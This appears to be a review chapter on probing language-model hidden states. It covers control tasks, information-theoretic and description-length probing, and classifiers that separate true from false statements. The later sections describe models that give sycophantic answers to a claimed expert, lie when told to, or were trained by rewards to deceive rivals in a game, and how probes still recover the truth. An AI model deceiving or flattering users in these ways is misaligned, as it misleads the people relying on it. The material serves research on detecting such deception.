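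Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until it gives the correct labels in the training set as high a probability as possible. The researcher then tests it on examples that were not in that set. With several possible labels, a linear classifier computes one score per label and applies softmax, as the model's own output step does. Many researchers use a small neural network instead, often called a multilayer perceptron or MLP. For a hidden state *h*, a network with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ computes

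*p*(label) = softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

The function *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. This extra step lets the network respond to combinations, such as two features that matter only when both are present, which a linear classifier cannot do. It also gives the network more capacity to memorise. Suppose a hidden state encodes which word it belongs to and nothing else. A classifier can still learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "the" is not, and it will score well even though the hidden state doesn't encode part of speech.

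### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They took hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer, and built a control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
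3. Give the word that tag wherever it appears, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of classifier on the same hidden states with these new tags, and test it.

If "dog" draws the tag for prepositions, it counts as a preposition in every sentence. No grammatical knowledge helps with such labels. The classifier has to identify the word from its hidden state and remember the tag, so its score shows how well it can memorise. The measure that Hewitt and Liang propose is

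selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose there are two equally common tags, and 90 of 100 test words also appeared in training. A classifier that memorised perfectly would get those 90 right and guess about 5 of the other 10, so the highest expected score on the control task is 95%. A classifier that scores 96% on the real tags and 94% on the random ones has a selectivity of 2 points. It can memorise almost everything, so memorised words could explain most of its 96%. Another classifier that scores 95% and 60% on the same two tasks has a selectivity of 35 points, and memorisation is much less likely to explain its success.

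The table gives some of the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear classifier on the real grammar task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. A network with a hundredth of the hidden units did almost as well on the real task, so nearly all the large network's extra capacity was unnecessary there. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a network, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

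Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read, not because it represents grammar better.

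Low selectivity means that a classifier could have memorised the real task, but it doesn't prove that it did. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word grammatically depends on, a network scored 92.3% and a simpler classifier scored 89.0%. The network had a selectivity slightly below zero, but it may still have found real grammatical information that the simpler classifier could not find. Hewitt and Liang accept that a network can be the better choice in such cases.

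### How the control depends on the hidden states

Control tasks are based on the assumption that random labels test only the classifier, because no model could have learned them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this on GPT-2 by running the same control on a copy with random parameters. They compared a linear classifier and a network with a third method, which adjusts prompt vectors, much as OptiPrompt does, until GPT-2 itself produces the right tag. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

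| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Network | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Adjusted vectors | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |

The control measures both the classifier and how easily a method can tell words apart in a given set of hidden states. In the last two columns, the network's score on random tags is 24 points lower with an untrained GPT-2 than with the trained one. Hewitt and Liang's results also support this, although their untrained model scored higher. Their linear classifier scored about 76% on random tags with an untrained version of ELMo and 71% with the trained first layer. The untrained version kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which may be why words remained so easy to identify.

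The best method also depends on which kind of control is used. With random parameters, the adjusted vectors scored barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, so they seem to learn very little by themselves. By selectivity they come last, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the network and 40.8 for the linear classifier. Li and colleagues trust the random-parameter control. It tests more directly whether a result depends on what the model learned in training, while selectivity is more useful for choosing between classifiers on one fixed set of hidden states.

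### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning it. They argue that a probe should estimate mutual information, the amount by which seeing the hidden states *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the entropy of the property, its average uncertainty in bits:

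H(*T*) = −[sum over all labels *t* of *p*(*t*) × log₂ *p*(*t*)]

A label that is true half the time and false the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the label *T* that remains once the hidden states *R* are known. Nobody can compute it directly, but any classifier gives an upper limit, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct label. If a classifier always assigns the correct label a probability of 90%, this average is 0.15 bits, so the hidden states carry at least 0.85 bits of information about the label. The lower a classifier's average, the tighter the limit. On this view, researchers should use the best classifier they can train, however large, and have no reason to penalise memorisation.

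The objection to probing itself follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence *S*, and no computation on a sentence can add information about *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*)

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. It is then possible in principle to work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence, so they cannot carry less information than it does either:

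I(*T*; *R*) = I(*T*; *S*)

The amount of information is therefore known before any experiment, and it is the same for every model that meets the assumption, including one with random parameters. A perfect classifier would measure how far sentences determine their grammar, which is a property of language rather than BERT.

Real classifiers fall well short of this limit. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of the sentence. In theory, BERT's hidden states must carry at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because each state reveals which word it belongs to. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. With limited training data, the classifier could not extract all the information in the hidden states.

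The theorem therefore refutes the claim that probes measure how much information a model has added. It leaves open whether a model has put information into a form that is easy to use, which Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to study instead. Their alternative to control tasks subtracts the information in a simpler representation, such as fastText, but Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

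### Measuring effort by description length

One way to measure ease of extraction is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe a sender, Alice, who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the hidden states. If both have the same classifier and it assigns probability *p* to a label, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ *p* bits. The total must also include the bits needed for Bob to obtain the classifier, since he does not start with a trained one.

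Their "online code" does this by training in stages. Alice sends a first block of labels without any classifier. Both sides train identical classifiers on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − [sum over later blocks of log₂ *p*(labels in the block)]

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and each *p* comes from a classifier trained only on earlier blocks.

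Suppose Alice has 100 true-or-false labels and sends them in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If a classifier trained on those 10 labels assigns 80% probability to each correct label in the next block, that block takes 9.7 bits. If retraining raises the probability to 95%, the last block takes 4.4 bits, for a total of 24. With a different set of 100 labels, the classifier might learn more slowly, reaching only 60% and then 80%, for a total of 51 bits. Both classifiers could reach the same accuracy after training on all 100 labels, but the shorter code shows that the first set was easier to learn from the hidden states.

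Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a network with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

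On the word vectors, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more examples to reach that accuracy, and the code for the random tags was nearly twice as long. Accuracy gave this misleading ranking in eight of ten classifier settings on this layer, while code length gave it in none.

Another version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the classifier's weights and removes unneeded parts of the network as it does so. For the real tags, 33 to 75 units remained in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for the random ones. The two codes agreed closely here, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which the variational code was often much too long and the online code was not. The online code is also easier to run, because it only requires training an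 ordinary classifier several times.

A code length depends on the hidden states, the kind of classifier, how it learns and the number of examples, so it is meaningful mainly when compared with another code length for the same data.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in terms of what an observer with limited computing power can use. In their example, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original text under Shannon's theory, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else can't use that information until the message is decrypted.

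They first fix a set *V* of classifiers that the observer may use. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average −log₂ probability of the correct label that any classifier in *V* can achieve when given *X*. H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average it can achieve without *X*. If *V* contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies. If *V* contains only linear classifiers, the definition measures what a linear classifier can extract from *X*.

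Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, each either 1 or −1 with equal chance, and a property holds when they differ. The hidden state determines the property, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. The usable information for a linear classifier is 0, because neither number helps predict the property without the other. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this increase does not break the data-processing inequality, because the multiplication adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

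This answers the claim that all models are equivalent, but it makes every result relative to *V*. It also assumes that the observer finds the best classifier in *V*, which requires enough training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) drops that assumption and finds that, with very little training data, an observer who uses BERT's large hidden states can do worse than one who ignores the input and predicts from the label frequencies.

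### Facts that the classifier has not seen

A reader who knows English can work out most parts of speech from the sentence, so a large enough classifier can learn to do so too. But nothing in the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" shows whether it is true. The equation of Pimentel and colleagues still holds formally, since someone with a complete list of birthplaces could label the sentence from its text alone. However, a small classifier trained on other people's birthplaces has no such list, so the text gives it almost no usable information about where Dante was born.

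If the classifier correctly labels statements about many people absent from its training data, it cannot have learned those facts from its training labels. The obvious source is the model's parameters, which turned the text into hidden states. The choice of classifier therefore matters less than it does for grammar. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained both linear classifiers and higher-capacity neural networks to detect false or unsupported answers. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The two kinds of classifier differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

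The argument holds only if the test facts don't appear in any form in the classifier's training set. If that set contains "Florence is Dante's birthplace", the classifier can learn from that sentence's label whether "Dante was born in Florence" is true. Researchers therefore need to split the data by fact rather than by sentence.

When a classifier is tested on different facts from those it was trained on, the original control task is of little use. Random labels for one group of facts cannot help it predict random labels for another, so even a classifier that can memorise a great deal will score at chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) encountered this problem when predicting statistics of short word sequences, with different sequences in training and testing. The control did worse than always predicting the average, which gave it a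 negative score on the scale used. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, rejects control tasks for a related reason. It argues that there is no link between a word and its letter count for a classifier to memorise. That holds only if the test words are new, since a classifier could otherwise memorise the count for each word.

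Training and test facts may still share a pattern that has nothing to do with knowing them. Suppose a researcher collects the birthplaces of 1,000 people, half of them born in Paris and the rest spread over 99 other cities. For each person, the researcher writes one true statement and one false one, choosing the false city at random. Paris then appears in 500 true statements and only about 5 false ones. A classifier that outputs "true" whenever the city is Paris and "false" otherwise gets about 75% right, and does equally well on people outside the training data. It only needs to detect from the hidden states that the sentence mentions Paris. The researcher can remove this pattern by making each city appear as often in false statements as in true ones.

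A control task can also target such a pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between hidden states and labels. The classifiers trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. For birthplaces, an equivalent control would shuffle "true" and "false" among all statements that name the same city.

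### Text-only baselines

Targeted controls test only for patterns the researcher has thought of. A broader check is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the one trained on the model's hidden states. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) did this with a classifier that received only word counts, weighted so that rare words mattered more. This classifier performed clearly worse. Word choice alone therefore did not explain the hidden-state classifier's performance, although patterns in word order or context still could.

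*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how much a text-only classifier can reveal. It studies benchmark contamination, in which a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. Some researchers had tried to detect contamination by training a classifier to separate texts the model had seen from texts it had not. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, the seen texts are Wikipedia passages from before a cutoff date and the unseen texts are from after it. The two groups therefore differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model has seen them.

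Braun's control used only surface features: short character sequences, length, punctuation, averaged word vectors, and the probabilities an unrelated language model gave each text. It separated the two WikiMIA groups with about 86% accuracy. A classifier on hidden states could match that accuracy without detecting any trace of memory, so Braun draws no conclusion about contamination from this dataset.

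The same control scored between 49% and 52% on texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, and about 51% on PIQA, a question set. Other researchers had added a random selection of the PIQA questions to a model's training data. On these well-matched sets, the hidden states gave no reliable sign of which texts the model had seen, even when the PIQA questions had appeared 50 times in training. One of the four PIQA tests looked significant at first (*p* = 0.0075), but not after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction for surface differences (*p* = 0.07). The method can miss small effects, so the hidden states may still hold some information about which texts the model had seen.

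Subtracting the text-only score from the score on hidden states does not reliably correct for a poorly matched dataset. Braun tested this in simulations with no real effect to find. The subtraction produced a false alarm 3% of the time when the surface control had 96 features and 99% of the time when the control had 1,200. The difference between the scores grew only because the extra features made the control harder to train, which lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%.

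Even a well-trained text classifier can be too weak a baseline. A language model's hidden states may make a sentence's topic and style, as well as its truth, easier to extract than word counts do. A classifier trained on hidden states could then outperform the text-only one by using the same surface pattern more efficiently. Hidden states from another language model that was not trained on the facts would be a stricter baseline, but an ordinary pretrained model is unsuitable because it may have learned them too.

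The text-only classifier should also receive all the words that went into the hidden state. A hidden state taken after the answer contains information about the answer's wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) flags this problem in a method for detecting hallucinations, where even the hidden state meant to come from before the answer encoded the answer's text. Braun avoids the problem by taking hidden states only from the question. A classifier for true and false statements has to use the whole statement, so the dataset must match true and false statements closely enough that a text-only classifier scores close to chance.

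## Classifiers that separate true from false statements, and where they fail

In 2022 and 2023, several groups reported classifiers that could tell true statements from false ones on topics absent from the classifiers' training data. Some concluded that language models have a truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. Later researchers found that many such classifiers fail when the wording, the task or the instructions change. Some of these failures come from the classifier and others from the model, and distinguishing them takes careful experiments.

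### Early evidence for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran short true and false statements on six topics, including cities and animals, through two open models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and saved hidden states from five of the 32 layers. They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to label the statements, as described by Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. The network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. It transferred well, and Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, count this among the promising early results. Servedio and colleagues confirmed the earlier findings only in part and found that classifiers still had trouble with more realistic statements built from models'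 own answers to questions.

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), argued that a linear classifier is enough, at least for larger models. Their method, mass-mean probing, averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts the second average from the first:

truth direction = mean of true statements − mean of false statements

If the mean hidden state is (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones, the direction is the difference, (2, 0). A new statement with hidden state (5, 3) scores 5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 10, and one with hidden state (1, 3) scores 2, so the first is more likely to be true. Marks and Tegmark found that this simple method identified truth directions better than other linear methods. They also altered hidden states along the direction to see whether the model's output changed.

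### Finding truth without labels

These methods need statements that a person has already labelled as true or false, which is a problem if the labels are wrong or nobody knows the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), that uses no labels in training. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

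CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's hidden state for each version. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the classifier can't simply detect which word comes last. A linear classifier turns each adjusted hidden state into a probability of being true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the one for the "No" version, training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

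consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. With this loss alone, the classifier could assign 0.5 to every statement. The confidence loss prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero, but it would also be zero if both probabilities were zero, so CCS needs both terms.

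| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the third row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes". However, the loss would be the same if every answer were reversed, so it doesn't determine which side is "true". Burns and colleagues used the labels to make this one choice for each test set, picking the assignment that gave the higher accuracy.

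The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their preference for one answer, and a linear classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. More than half of CCS's average gain over the models' answers came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%.

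Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain the right answer when the output is wrong. It is weaker evidence about stored facts, because many of the datasets test questions about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive.

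### Unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature

CCS depends on the assumption that few properties other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question is. Let *h* be 1 if a question contains the letter "k" and 0 if it doesn't, and let a classifier output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then

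consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*]² = 0

The classifier has a perfect loss even though it detects only the letter "k". The proof doesn't show that a linear classifier could compute this property from the hidden states, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice.

One experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the classifier's starting weights, it perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

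A more realistic version added a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks it is positive." CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that CCS may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified but explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS runs reproduced her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics.

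The consistency loss also seems to contribute little. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, doesn't use consistency, but its predictions on the same pairs were similar to those of CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to an implicit assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, and CCS then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

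A classifier trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the right answers were still decodable. Labels specify which feature the classifier should find, but they single out truth only if they match no other property. Early classifiers did not meet this condition.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and tested the classifiers on negated versions of the statements. A classifier that detects truth should reverse its answer when "not" turns the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" into the false "The city of Paris is not in France." Instead, the classifiers lost accuracy, by roughly 20% according to Azizian and colleagues.

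One explanation is that the classifier learned whether the names in a sentence belong together. A matching pair, such as Paris and France, makes "The city of Paris is in France" true but makes its negation false. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) described two directions that fit this account. One separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences. The other does so in affirmative sentences but gives reversed results in negated ones. A classifier trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two directions apart and may use a mixture of them.

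In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed that this mixture depends on the layer. They trained a separate linear classifier at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 on, the classifiers were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, classifiers trained the same way worked on both the original form and negated statements.

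At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the general direction accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Levinstein and Herrmann's result is therefore good evidence against a particular classifier, but it doesn't show that models have no general representation of truth. It also means high accuracy on statements similar to those in the training data is a poor guide to choosing a layer.

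### Misspelt, reordered and translated statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether truth remains decodable when statements look less like ordinary text. They used ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset was Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The other three came from multiple-choice tests, with each question joined to one of its possible answers.

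They altered the statements in five ways:

- random typos, from one to five characters per statement
- stray punctuation marks, every 25 characters at first and every 5 at most
- negation, with the label reversed
- unusual word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each version of a dataset, they trained a linear classifier and a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's on the hidden state of the last token. They also used P(True), which doesn't require a trained classifier. They showed the model six examples, asked it whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

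To measure how unfamiliar a statement is to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token given the tokens before it)

If a model gives every token a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10, and at 1% it is 100. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on a model from the OLMo family, whose training data are public. Versions of the dataset whose six-token sequences were more common in the training data tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

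On the original version of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. When the statements were altered with typos, punctuation or unusual word order, AUC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUC more, even though it didn't measurably raise perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the drops. Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) but didn't affect the two trained classifiers.

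Haller and colleagues summarised the results by fitting a line to AUC against perplexity. The table gives the line's slope for the neural network, with the standard error. A more negative slope means that AUC falls faster as perplexity rises.

| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
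| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −1.45 ± 0.18 | −0.40 ± 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that AUC falls whatever the model, but the Gemma models hardly support this. Gemma 3 4B had a slope close to zero on both datasets. That may not be a sign of robustness, because if a classifier does badly on the original statements, its AUC can't fall much further. They excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUC started at 0.59. It is also unclear whether larger models are more fragile. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slopes of the Llama models with both trained classifiers, but on Azaria and Mitchell's statements its slope with P(True) was flatter than that of the 8B model.

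When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUC was higher than with all the questions but fell at least as fast. The decline was steeper for some topics than others, with a slope of −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for world history. Familiarity didn't explain the difference, but length might explain part of it, since the average world history item had 238 words and the average sociology item had 22.

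### What a retrained classifier can show

A classifier trained on English statements may fail on French ones because the model separates true from false along a different direction in French. Haller and colleagues therefore trained and tested each classifier on statements altered in the same way, so that it could use whatever direction worked for those statements. If the classifier still does badly, they infer that the model separates true from false less well in the altered statements.

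Their result on negation shows the value of this design. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negated statements, but classifiers trained on negated statements did as well on them as on the originals. The hidden states therefore contained the information, and the earlier failure came from the classifiers.

A low score after retraining is harder to interpret. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the layers where truth becomes decodable differ between tasks, so another layer might have worked better for French or for misspelt text. Reordering can also change the last token, since a sentence about a city that normally ends with the country's name may now begin with it. A typo in a name or a date can remove the fact from the sentence or make a true statement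 false.

P(True) provides some independent support because its AUC also fell as perplexity rose, and it has no classifier to retrain or layer to choose. The inference is therefore reasonable for the Llama and OLMo models, but it is about how well they process unfamiliar text, not which facts they have stored.

### One truth direction or many

Azizian and colleagues looked for a common direction across seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They had a model answer the questions and trained linear classifiers to predict from its hidden states whether each answer was right. Classifiers trained on one set worked fairly well on similar ones, such as another collection of general knowledge questions, but most did much worse outside the set they were trained on.

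The directions had little in common. Azizian and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. A classifier trained on six sets at once didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted combination of the six separate directions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a different conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. A classifier trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But it did barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend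 to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectation.

When Ying and colleagues trained one classifier on all the types, it did well on every one. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found from the hidden states and trained a new classifier on what remained. The first few directions worked across all types. After removing these, they still found directions that worked on one type and were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that there are both general and type-specific truth directions, and that a classifier trained on one type may use a mixture of the two.

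The two groups' results are more compatible than their conclusions. When Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven sets, including the one they tested on, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on that set alone. Both groups therefore found that a single direction can fit many tasks if the training data include all of them. Neither result shows that such a direction will work on a new kind of task, and Azizian and colleagues' test on the seventh set is evidence that it often won't. The groups also used different labels. Ying and colleagues mostly asked whether a given statement is true, while Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model's own answer is right, and the signs of an arithmetic mistake may have little in common with the signs of a failure to recall a name.

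Low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that hidden states vary a lot in their first number, with a variance of 100, and little in their second, with a variance of 1. Two classifiers with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, as if they were nearly opposite. But the second number hardly changes, so they rank most statements in a similar way. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each dimension by how much the data vary, using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

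similarity of *a* and *b* = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

For the two classifiers above, this gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. In the experiments, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well classifiers transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure.

Even within one subject, the truth direction depends on what the model has to do. Poulis and colleagues found that classifiers could detect truth in early to middle layers for simple facts about cities, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement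 also made the truth direction in the early and middle layers almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question.

### When truth coincides with another property

A classifier can also fail because its training data give it no reason to prefer truth to some other property. Suppose a researcher asks a model where Dante was born, supplies either "Florence" or "Venice" as the answer, and records the hidden states. The prompt includes an instruction to answer honestly or to answer falsely, which gives four combinations:

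| Answer | "Answer honestly" | "Answer falsely" |
|---|---|---|
| "Florence" | True, follows the instruction | True, breaks the instruction |
| "Venice" | False, breaks the instruction | False, follows the instruction |

If the researcher trains a classifier only on honest prompts, every true answer follows the instruction and every false one breaks it, so the training data can't determine whether the classifier learns truth or instruction-following. The two properties give different rankings only when the prompt asks for a false answer. A classifier that learned truth will then rank "Florence" first, while one that learned instruction-following will rank "Venice" first. Likelihood creates the same problem, because after an honest prompt the model usually also assigns "Florence" the higher probability.

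Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained linear classifiers to read the secret value from hidden states in conversations with allies, where the true value is also the answer the game calls for. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a classifier's AUCs for the true value and for the called-for answer must add up to one.

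One model, Gemma 2 9B, had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. At its last layer, the classifiers trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. Classifiers trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true value was still decodable, although the first score alone might suggest that the model had hidden or lost it. The classifiers trained on both kinds had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture of conversations may not account for the whole improvement.

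The prompt states the value, so these classifiers may have detected a copy of it that the model retained, and the game doesn't test stored knowledge. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. Classifiers trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely there.

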